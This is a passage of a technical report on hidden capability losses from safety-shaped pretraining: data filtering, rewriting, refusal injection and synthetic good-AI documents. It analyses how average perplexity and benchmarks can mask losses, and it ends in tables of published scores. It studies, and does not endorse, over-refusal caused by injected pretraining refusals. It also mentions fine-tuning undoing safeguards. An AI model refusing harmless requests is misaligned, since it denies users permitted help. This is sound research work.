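# Hidden capability losses from safety-shaped pretraining

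## What safety-shaped pretraining changes in a model's training data

A large language model learns by predicting trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is dangerous or abusive, and some describes how AI systems behave. In safety-shaped pretraining, developers deliberately change this text to make the model safer, by removing passages, rewriting them, labeling them or adding new ones. Researchers who publish such work mostly report that the model lost little or nothing on public tests of general ability. How far to trust those reports depends on what the tests can detect, which in turn depends on how the data was changed.

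### How a model trains, and what loss measures

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the data. The model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Midtraining, which some researchers call annealing, continues this process on a smaller and richer mix of data. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion, which included longer documents, higher-quality sources and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but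 does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and, usually, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

A model gets its knowledge mainly from the earlier stages of training. When Anthropic's researchers taught a model the same material once as ordinary documents and once as chat transcripts, the documents gave better factual recall. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model learns from chat data mostly how to use what it already knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) goes further, arguing that pretraining gives a model its capabilities almost indiscriminately and post-training only brings them out in a usable form. If this is right, post-training is a poor place to repair a gap left by earlier filtering.

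The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on it; at one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and it is easier to picture: at a perplexity of 10 the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both figures are averages over whatever text the developer picked for the measurement.

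### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is to filter out unwanted text. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining already uses crude filters that drop certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, but these remove only a small amount of data. Newer filters target whole subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, so they searched every document for terms on a blocklist. One version of their pipeline dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while a more careful version used a small classifier to judge the flagged documents.

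Both versions keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford built a filter that marks individual tokens instead, and used it to keep medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of their models while leaving biology in. They tried two ways of treating marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but is not trained to predict it. This keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something from the token as context. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces the token, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. Rathi and Radford filter tokens because models can learn from fragments. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on English pages with only occasional French sentences, yet researchers could get basic French out of it. A document filter can catch such fragments only by also discarding the harmless text around them.

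Filters miss some target text and remove some harmless text. Each harmless passage that a filter removes is a false positive. Recall is the share of target text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that was target text. A stricter threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. People who build safety filters tend to accept that trade, and much of the worry about side effects begins with this choice. O'Brien and colleagues say that they erred towards over-filtering. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored each text with two classifiers and used the more alarming score.

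Removal also reduces the number of training tokens. If the filtered model trained on less text, researchers could not separate the effect of the missing subject from that of a shorter run, so they add replacement data, which changes the mix a second time. Tice and colleagues, who filtered discussion of AI out of one model's data, removed 9.30% of the pretraining set and replaced it by resampling at random from what remained. The model still saw 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion of them were distinct, and the surviving text counted for about a tenth more than before. O'Brien and colleagues refilled one model's midtraining data with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, to keep the share of scientific text roughly level. The two methods would probably leave different weaknesses. Random refilling spreads the replacement across all subjects, so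 those close to the filtered one make up a smaller share of the data, while refilling with cleared documents maintains their share. A masking token filter leaves the documents in place and reduces the number of tokens from which the model learns.

Some developers rewrite harmful text instead of removing it. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn harmful web pages into explanatory prose, producing more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting is meant to keep the facts, but it loses the original voice, so a model that sees only the rewritten version sees the subject in the tone of a lesson. Labelling changes the text less. The same researchers kept harmful passages in the data and inserted a warning marker into them, so that the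 model learns to associate the marker with such text. A modified generation procedure can then steer away from continuations that make the marker likely.

The same project also added refusals to the pretraining data, where they are normally rare. Maini and colleagues took the web texts with the worst scores, 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and turned each into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson. This adds many polite refusals near words such as "malware" and "fraud". Where the dialogue replaces the original page, the information on that page is also lost.

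The fourth kind of change adds synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* explains that models read a lot of discussion about AI turning on its makers, which could shape what they expect an AI to do. Tice and colleagues therefore added generated papers, news articles and stories in which AI systems act well under pressure, making up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. Anthropic has trained base models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on generated documents about its constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) mixed such documents one to one with ordinary pretraining text late in training, at budgets from a million to a billion tokens. This kind of change removes nothing from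 the data, so any capability loss would come from the shift in emphasis, since late training on a narrow mix can erode what the model learned before.

### What one current developer reports

Developers now make these changes when training production models. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their post, including synthetic documents, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example of filtering. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 950 billion in midtraining.

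The safety filtering on Reflection's list is fairly modest. The company removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages so that the model would memorise less, took out text that is "not safe for work", removed or redacted several categories of personal data, and scrubbed sensitive identifying information from the whole pretraining set. It plans to detect individual harms in future training data. Its account of this filtering includes no figures for the amount of text removed or any effect on the model's abilities.

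This gap is noticeable because Reflection measured its quality filters closely. It found that the standard rules for cleaning web data throw out a good deal of high-quality technical writing, so it wrote separate filters for mathematics, code and science. It then applied the standard rules to the curated pages on those subjects in its final mixture, and they would have discarded 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject. It also built a small test set to catch particular errors in its quality classifiers. One example is a well-written document on a taboo subject, which a classifier might mistake for a bad one. Of 47 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text, 6.7 trillion survived quality selection. A weakness in a finished model could therefore come from a safety filter or from the earlier removal of relevant text for other reasons.

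Reflection tests changes to its pretraining recipe by training a ladder of smaller models with and without each change, then working out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. It treats differences of less than 5% as noise and also checks that a change does not hurt later evaluations. The loss in its overall scaling results comes from in-house collections of web and code text. A filter could pass a test like this and still make the model worse at kinds of writing that make up little of either collection. To guard against a related problem, forgetting base knowledge while the model acquired new skills, Reflection kept high-quality pretraining text at 10% of the mix in the first stage of midtraining.

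### Missing, unelicited and refused

The capability loss from a data change is the difference in ability between a model trained on the changed data and a matched unfiltered model, trained in the same way on the original data. Most published estimates rest on standard benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). A slice is a defined subset of test material, such as one subject, dialect or genre. A hidden loss is a fall in ability on some slice that does not appear in the reported scores.

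A model can give a wrong answer, or no answer, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. It may never have learned the relevant material, which is the intended effect of filtering a subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' models fit this description, since they lacked the filtered biology but could use it when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

Alternatively, the model may have the ability but not show it on the test. Baines and colleagues give a clear example, though it concerns motives rather than skill. They midtrained a model on a fictional trading charter, and after fine-tuning it followed the charter in 90% of the decisions where the charter and profit conflicted. When they changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%, yet the model still knew the charter's clauses about as well as before. If they had tested only its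 decisions, midtraining would have seemed to have taught it almost nothing.

A model may also know the answer but decline to give it because post-training taught it to refuse. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 difficult research questions, Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%; excluding refusals, its accuracy was 39.8%. Reflection did not count refusals separately on three other biology tests, so a refusal there scored as a wrong answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between filtering, which limits what a model learns in pretraining, and later safety training, which teaches a capable model to reject harmful behaviour. Further fine-tuning can help tell the two apart. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining, whereas their filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to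 10,000 steps.

This report covers abilities that a model never acquired and abilities that it has but does not show. It also covers a less clear case between the two, where refusals added to the pretraining text lead a model to refuse a harmless question that it could have answered. It does not cover refusal that comes from post-training, because changes to pretraining data do not cause it.

The question is whether standard benchmarks and average perplexity can detect the losses that safety-shaped pretraining would cause. Researchers have reason to suspect losses in five areas: long-tail knowledge (facts that appear in only a few training documents), harmless subjects close to a filtered one, dialect and informal language, fiction and other creative writing, and the ability to recognise harmful text.

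## How an average score hides a real loss

Average loss and benchmark accuracy each combine a model's results on many kinds of text into one number. A model can get much worse at one kind while that number barely changes, because that kind is rare in the test or missing from it, or because the model improved on other kinds.

### Dilution

Suppose that a test set consists of several slices, and that slice s holds a share wₛ of the tokens. The average loss is then a weighted sum:

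L = Σ wₛ · Lₛ

If the loss on one slice of the data rises by d and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by w · d, where w is the slice's share of the tokens. For example, if a filter raised the loss by 0.5 nats on a slice with 0.2% of the tokens, perplexity on that slice would rise by 65%, say from 10 to 16.5. The average loss would rise by 0.001 nats, so overall perplexity would rise by 0.1%, say from 10 to 10.01.

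Developers usually compute perplexity with this weighting. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training corpus assembled from many smaller datasets, weights each dataset by its size when it reports perplexity for the whole corpus. Small sources therefore have little effect on the average, and an ability can depend on a very small share of the tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) measured one such share. To test how well models use information from far back in a long government report, the study picked out the tokens that a reference model predicted easily with the whole document in view, but much less well with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. These made up 1.42% of the test text. A half-nat rise in loss on all of them would add 0.007 nats to the average.

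The extreme case is a single wrong token in a long text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model of a common type copies some long string correctly and confidently, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss. The gap between the two averages shrinks as the strings get longer, because the mistake raises the loss at one position and the average covers all of them. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token. The researchers tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using a string of zeros and the same string with a one at the end, and the results followed it with some noise. Forgetting a rare fact affects the average in much the same way. If a model forgets the year of a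 battle, its loss rises on a token or two, and it predicts the rest of the page as well as before.

Benchmarks dilute losses too. MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 in each. If accuracy in one subject falls by 20 points, a score that counts all subjects equally falls by 20/57, or 0.35 points. If the score counts all questions equally and the subject has only 100 of them, the fall is 0.14 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sampling error of such a score as

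SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n the number of questions. For a model that gets about half of MMLU right, this comes to 0.42 points, which is more than the whole effect.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the noise, as Miller explains, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong, but the gain here is modest. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected public results for models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. In a typical MMLU comparison, one of the two models was right and the other wrong on 14% of the questions. At that rate the standard error on the difference is still about 0.32 points, so a 20-point drop in one subject would look like noise in the average score. A filtered model and its matched unfiltered model probably differ on more questions, since they come from separate training runs.

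The subject scores would reveal such a fall. A 20-point drop is much larger than the sampling error, which is about 5 points on 100 questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced MMLU, recommended the test for finding a model's blind spots and reported results by subject. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 43.9%, but its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. A developer who publishes only the average leaves out the more informative subject scores, which it has already computed.

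Such uneven profiles are common. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs swapped rank between questions on science and questions on art and sports. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tried to measure how well a benchmark's total represents its parts. For each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, they grouped the questions that a model treats alike and computed an index that is high when accuracy is similar across groups of similar size. When they pruned near-duplicate questions from the uneven benchmarks, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable, but scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often shifted by statistically significant amounts. A developer might use a test like PubMedQA to check that a biology filter hadn't harmed a model's medical knowledge. Like an average score, the index weights each group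 by size, so a group with 1% of the questions hardly affects it.

### Tests that leave the affected text out

When a test has no items for a skill, that skill has zero weight in the average score, so even a large loss in it doesn't show. The standard benchmarks cover exam subjects, common sense and arithmetic. None of them tests whether a model can write a convincing villain, follow a conversation in dialect or distinguish a threat from a joke.

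Even a carefully designed evaluation can leave out the subjects where a loss is most likely. To check for side effects of filtering out text related to biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues used two parts of MMLU, one with the 53 subjects outside biology and the other with high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because those subjects overlap with the knowledge the filter targets. That is reasonable, since a lower score there would partly be the intended effect. But virology also includes vaccination and the common cold, and a loss on those questions could not lower either score.

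Average perplexity can also hide a loss if a developer takes the test text from the filtered corpus. That corpus lacks both the text the filter targeted and the harmless passages it removed by mistake. A filtered model might even score better on this test than an unfiltered one, because all of its training was on text of that kind.

Adding the missing items requires knowing what they are. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for finding the kinds of text on which two models differ, points out that researchers often cannot tell in advance which groups matter. If the training data was filtered, they can start by looking at what the filter removed.

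### Floors and ceilings

A test can't show a capability loss in a model that already scores at chance. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. Filtering their pretraining data could have removed everything they knew about law or chemistry without changing these scores.

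Small models have improved since then, but the problem persists in individual subjects. GPT-3 had a respectable average but scored 26% in college chemistry, about what guessing would give. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 46% on MMLU overall, so it may also have been near chance in some of the harder subjects.

Guessing also makes a loss near the floor look smaller. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy on four-option questions is k + (1 − k)/4. In a hypothetical subject where k is 8%, the model scores 31%. If filtering destroys half of that knowledge, it scores 28%. On 100 questions, that three-answer difference is smaller than the sampling error.

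At the other end, a test can be so easy that a model passes it whatever the filter removed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe benchmarks such as HellaSwag and PIQA as covering abilities "that almost every child has". A model picks up this common sense from nearly every part of the web, so removing 5 or 10% of the pages leaves plenty to learn it from. A strong model's HellaSwag score would therefore probably stay steady after filtering even if the filter had damaged more specialised abilities.

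### Shortcuts in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions can also give a model credit for knowledge that it lacks. WMDP-Bio is a public test, written by experts, with four options per question. It covers harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a figure of 42%, and also reports that answers such as "All of the above" are usually right. Google's gemma-2b-it, the small model in that study, tended to choose "All of the above" even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list, where it no longer made sense.

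O'Brien and colleagues then tested how well capable models could do without seeing the questions. Shown only the four answer options, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three chose the right answer on the same 405 questions, 32% of the test. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

In response, the team built two harder versions of the test. The first, which they call the robust subset, drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second, a cloze version, removes the answer options from the prompt. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, correct for answer length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because 197 of the originals make sense only when the options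 are visible.

The unfiltered model scored 73% on the shortcut questions and 43% on the robust ones, so the full test overstated what it knew. The main danger when looking for a hidden loss is that shortcuts raise the score a model can get without knowing the subject. If a test of ordinary virology had the same flaw, a model that had lost all its virology knowledge could still score in the forties, and a careless reader would take that for partial knowledge.

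Shortcuts do not always make a loss look smaller. The scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fell by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions, but by only about 9 on the robust ones. This may be because many shortcut questions are also easy, so a model that knows a little biology can pick out the right option. If so, filtering out that knowledge lowers scores more on these questions than on hard ones that the model would have missed anyway. Whether or not this explanation is right, the size of a drop on such a test is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model has lost.

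The scoring procedure can matter as much as the questions. In a small exploratory test on one model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's output on GSM8K. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the outputs were identical. If a change to the pretraining data alters how a model formats its answers, such a rule could produce an apparent loss or hide a real one.

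### Data tuned to the benchmark

Developers choose their training data partly by benchmark scores, which affects what those scores can reveal later. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb's developers chose some of the filters for this large public web corpus by training models and comparing their HellaSwag scores. The filter that helped most was based on closing punctuation, and it removed about 30% of all tokens. The developers rejected it because it discarded too much data. The HellaSwag scores gave them no reason to reject it, although such a filter would presumably remove a lot of verse and chat.

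*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests choosing pretraining data for its similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers scored web documents on that similarity, kept the top tenth of the text and trained more than 500 models to compare the result with other recipes. On ten standard benchmarks, models trained on this selection needed about half the compute to match the accuracy of models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus. But this gain came "at the cost of broader capabilities". When the researchers targeted 39 other, more varied benchmarks instead, the models stayed competitive on the original ten.

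The paper also explains that DCLM came out of this kind of search, in which its developers tried different examples of good text and kept the ones that led to better benchmark results. O'Brien and colleagues started from DCLM, as did Tice and colleagues, who filtered discussion of AI from their data. The matched unfiltered models in both studies therefore already reflect a choice guided by standard benchmarks.

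If a recipe is close to the best one for a given benchmark, most changes to it will lower the score there, including changes that do no wider harm. A developer who tries many recipes and keeps the highest scorer will also tend to keep one whose score was partly luck, so the next run is likely to score lower even if the recipe is just as good. A small fall on a benchmark used for tuning is therefore weak evidence of general damage. A steady score is also weak evidence about the kinds of text that played no part in the tuning.

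Tuning can sometimes help reveal a loss. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific text to their midtraining data so that their unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, which made the filter's effect visible. The same approach would also work for a researcher who suspects a loss in a harmless slice such as medical advice, and who could first make sure that the unfiltered model is good at it.

In the 500-model study, larger models gained from text that smaller ones were better off without. The best policy was to keep only the top 3% of the text for small models, but the top 30% at a thousand times the compute. A developer who tests a safety filter on small models may therefore wrongly conclude that the removed text would be worthless to the full-sized model.

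### Gains that cancel losses

The average moves by the weighted sum of the changes in each slice, so gains on some slices can cancel losses on others. Suppose a filter triples a model's perplexity on a slice with 1% of the test tokens, which raises the loss there by 1.1 nats. A drop in loss of 0.011 nats on the other 99% would leave the average unchanged. Such a drop is plausible when other data replaces the filtered text, because the model then trains on more of the kinds of text that the filter left in.

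Gains on one benchmark can also hide losses on another. O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished unfiltered model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents to check whether unfamiliarity with the exam format was distorting their results. The model's accuracy rose by 9.7 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 0.5 on HellaSwag. It fell by 0.9 on PIQA and by 2.1 on MMLU, even though they had used MMLU's training questions. The average of the four scores rose by 1.8 points.

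Singh looked for the same effect among individual questions. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, the share of questions that only one of the two got right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case from a separate experiment, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 GSM8K questions, but switching from one method to the other changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

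Much of this turnover is close to random rather than a real loss. When Singh changed only the text sample used to calibrate the compression, the better of the two methods became the worse one in five of eight settings. To count as a hidden loss here, the newly wrong answers must cluster in one subject or style. Counting changed answers shows that an unchanged score could hide such a cluster, but finding it requires sorting the questions by kind.

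Perplexity allows another trade, between being right and being suitably unsure. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that faces two-way choices, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its preferred option the same probability c. Its loss is

L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A hypothetical model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% sure has a loss of 0.93. Another that is right 60% of the time and always 60% sure has a loss of 0.67, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. A change to the training data that made a model less accurate but also less confident could therefore look like an improvement.

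*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports a related case. The researchers used a standard technique to make Llama-2-7B handle longer inputs, then tested it on long arithmetic problems. At 16,384 tokens, overall perplexity fell from more than 100 to 15.4. But perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 that a blind guess among ten digits would give. The model had become much better at predicting the text of the problems but still could not solve them.

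### What an unchanged average does establish

Dilution also works in the other direction: the larger a slice is, the less it can lose without moving the average. Suppose that a measurement would have missed any rise in average loss smaller than e, and that the model improved by g on everything outside the slice. Then the loss on a slice with share w can have risen by at most

d = ( e + (1 − w) · g ) / w

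The table applies this to an invented test that can detect a change of 0.002 nats.

| Share of test tokens | Largest hidden rise, if the rest did not improve | Largest hidden rise, if the rest improved by 0.005 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 5% | 0.04 nats | 0.14 nats |
| 1% | 0.2 nats | 0.7 nats |
| 0.2% | 1 nat | 3.5 nats |

If the average score does not change, a developer can be confident that the model has not got much worse at ordinary news, reference pages or anything else that makes up a large part of the test. Most of what people ask a model to do draws on common material, so a filter that damaged the model's grasp of it would make the model worse for nearly everyone. The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If an MMLU average over subjects has moved by less than a point, no group of 20 subjects can have fallen by more than about 3 points on average unless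 others rose, but the model could have lost all its ability in a single subject.

Calculating the bound requires e, which developers seldom state. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none of the claimants had stated in advance how large a difference would count. If a small or noisy test shows no difference, e remains large, so performance could have dropped even on common material.

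*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) also gives direct evidence that average loss tracks useful ability. It reports that models with lower perplexity on short held-out texts consistently do better on short-text tasks. For long documents, the link is much weaker across different models, but it reappears when the models all descend from the same base model. This is encouraging for safety research, where the filtered model and its matched unfiltered model share an architecture and a training recipe, though not a base model. The survey also describes LongPPL, a measure that averages only over tokens that depend on distant context and correlates well with performance on long documents. Perplexity can therefore track a narrow ability too, provided that the average covers the tokens on which the ability depends.

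## What the published reports of small costs measured

Much of the evidence that safety-shaped pretraining reduces capabilities only slightly comes from three studies, each of which trained models with and without a change to the data. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and reported "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems and reported a drop of 2 to 4 points on an average of seven benchmarks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities. The individual scores changed more than these summaries suggest, and the tests cover only some of the areas where a loss is likely.

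### The models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion were a midtraining mix, half of it fresh web pages and most of the rest academic papers, instruction examples and Wikipedia articles. Their strong filter, which used the blocklist alone, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. For three other models, the classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged, in one stage or in both.

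The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, the test of weapons-related biology, and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments. The models are therefore weak for their size. The unfiltered one scores 53%, against 67% for OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size. The team also skipped instruction training, so all the scores come from base models.

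Tice and colleagues used the same model size and the same web corpus. Their unfiltered model starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) that O'Brien and colleagues had made at the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues then added generated documents about well-behaved AIs in three different ways:

- throughout training, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining;
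- in midtraining only, with 500 million tokens;
- after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of which half were generated documents and half repeated midtraining text.

They did the same with documents about badly behaved AIs. They also trained models on a corpus from which they had filtered out discussion of AI, with and without the good examples. They measured general ability only after all the models had gone through the same post-training.

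Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs. They used a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise weapons-related text, to score every pretraining document, and removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. This solves the replacement problem neatly, because the filtered model does not have to repeat text. The team described the models only as medium-sized and did not report the number of training tokens or the share of the data removed, so readers cannot compare their filter with one that removes 8% of documents.

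Training runs like these are expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate about $35,000 per model, and O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 compute contract for all their pretraining. Both teams report one model per recipe. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ a little because the starting parameters and data order are random, and a single run cannot show how much.

### Scores after filtering

The table gives the general scores of O'Brien and colleagues' five models, in percent. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

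| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Both | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Both | Both | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
| Both | Blocklist | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

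Three of the four filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, and the model trained with the strong filter averages half a point lower. In a blog post about the results, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that this surprised them, since the blocklist had removed roughly a tenth of the data. They came to think that developers more often filter too little than too much.

Most of the gains come from LAMBADA, a test that uses passages from novels. The best filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 7 points on LAMBADA and by 1.8 points on the average of all four tests. On the average of the other three tests, its lead was 0.1 points, and two of the four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one.

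There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would help a model finish a passage from a novel. Both models whose midtraining data went through the classifier did better on LAMBADA than the two whose midtraining data went through only the blocklist, so the makeup of the midtraining mix may have mattered. The unfiltered score is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues ran an exam-practice check that gave finished models extra multiple-choice training. Before that training, they put the unfiltered model at 51.87% on LAMBADA, which would cut the filtered model's lead from 7 points to about 2. Afterwards the unfiltered model scored 61.58% and the filtered one 61.73%. If about 36 million tokens of exam questions can raise a LAMBADA score by 8 to 10 points, a half-point change in an average that includes LAMBADA is weak evidence of what the filter did.

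MMLU shows a more consistent pattern. All four filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the two models with only the blocklist in midtraining had the largest falls. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error on the difference between two scores is at most about 0.6 points. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 1.7 points, though variation between training runs still could. But in the exam-practice check, the filtered model also trailed the unfiltered one on MMLU, by 1.0 points before the extra training and 2.0 points afterwards.

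The biology subjects probably do not account for the whole 1.7-point drop in MMLU. Only four of its 57 subjects are close to the filter's target. If the score is an average over subjects, those four would have had to fall by about 24 points each to cause the drop alone. A small loss spread over many subjects is at least as likely. That would be modest for a filter this crude, and O'Brien and colleagues mention slight regressions in MMLU, but the loss is not visible in the four-test average.

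Chen and colleagues report their results on a relative scale. For multiple-choice tests, the score of a filtered model is

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

so 1 means no change and 0 means that filtering has reduced the model to guessing. Accuracy on the weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, a third less. By the simple model of guessing in the previous section, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

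The filter thus removed a third of the little the model knew about weapons. The scores on harmless tests are less informative if the model was already poor at those tests. Chen and colleagues published these scores only relative to the unfiltered model, so a reader cannot tell whether that model scored 30% or 60% on MMLU. A model that does so poorly on the weapons questions may also have been close to chance in the harder harmless subjects, where it would have had little to lose.

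For prose and code, the team measured perplexity and converted it to the same scale:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

Because this score is based on average loss, a large increase in loss on a small part of the test barely changes it. If filtering raised the loss by half a nat on 1% of the prose test, perplexity would rise by about 0.5% and the score would fall from 1 to 0.995. Judging whether a drop of that size could be significant requires the test's margin of error, and Chen and colleagues do not state the smallest drop they could have detected.

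Their own results suggest a fair amount of noise. Filtering lowered mathematics scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. One variant of the filter, which combined the fine-tuned classifier with a second one that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. The team suggested that the second classifier, which had done best on synthetic test documents, did worse on real web text. That would explain why filtering failed to lower the score, but the increase looks more like chance, because removing text about weapons should not teach a model about weapons.

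The team plotted the harmful score against each harmless score at many thresholds, then gave detailed results for 0.939, where the weapons score fell by a third and no harmless score fell significantly. Choosing a threshold partly for its good harmless scores biases those scores slightly upward. A new pair of models at the same threshold would be a better test. The bias is probably small, because four of the five harmless tests showed no apparent damage across the thresholds, but it is another reason for caution about a loss of a point or two.

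### Scores after adding documents

Adding documents had a larger effect on the benchmarks than filtering did. It also produced a large safety gain. On scenario questions that offer one aligned and one misaligned action, Tice and colleagues' unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. With documents about good AIs throughout training, the figure was 9%.

The first row of the table gives the unfiltered model's general scores after post-training, in percent. The other rows show how many points eight other models scored above or below the unfiltered model. ARC Easy is the easier half of the ARC school-science questions. PopQA consists of short factual questions without answer options. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and CUTE tests understanding of how words are spelled.

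| Training data | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (score) | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% | 62% | 11% | 33% | 49% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Good-AI documents throughout | −2 | −11 | −5 | −11 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
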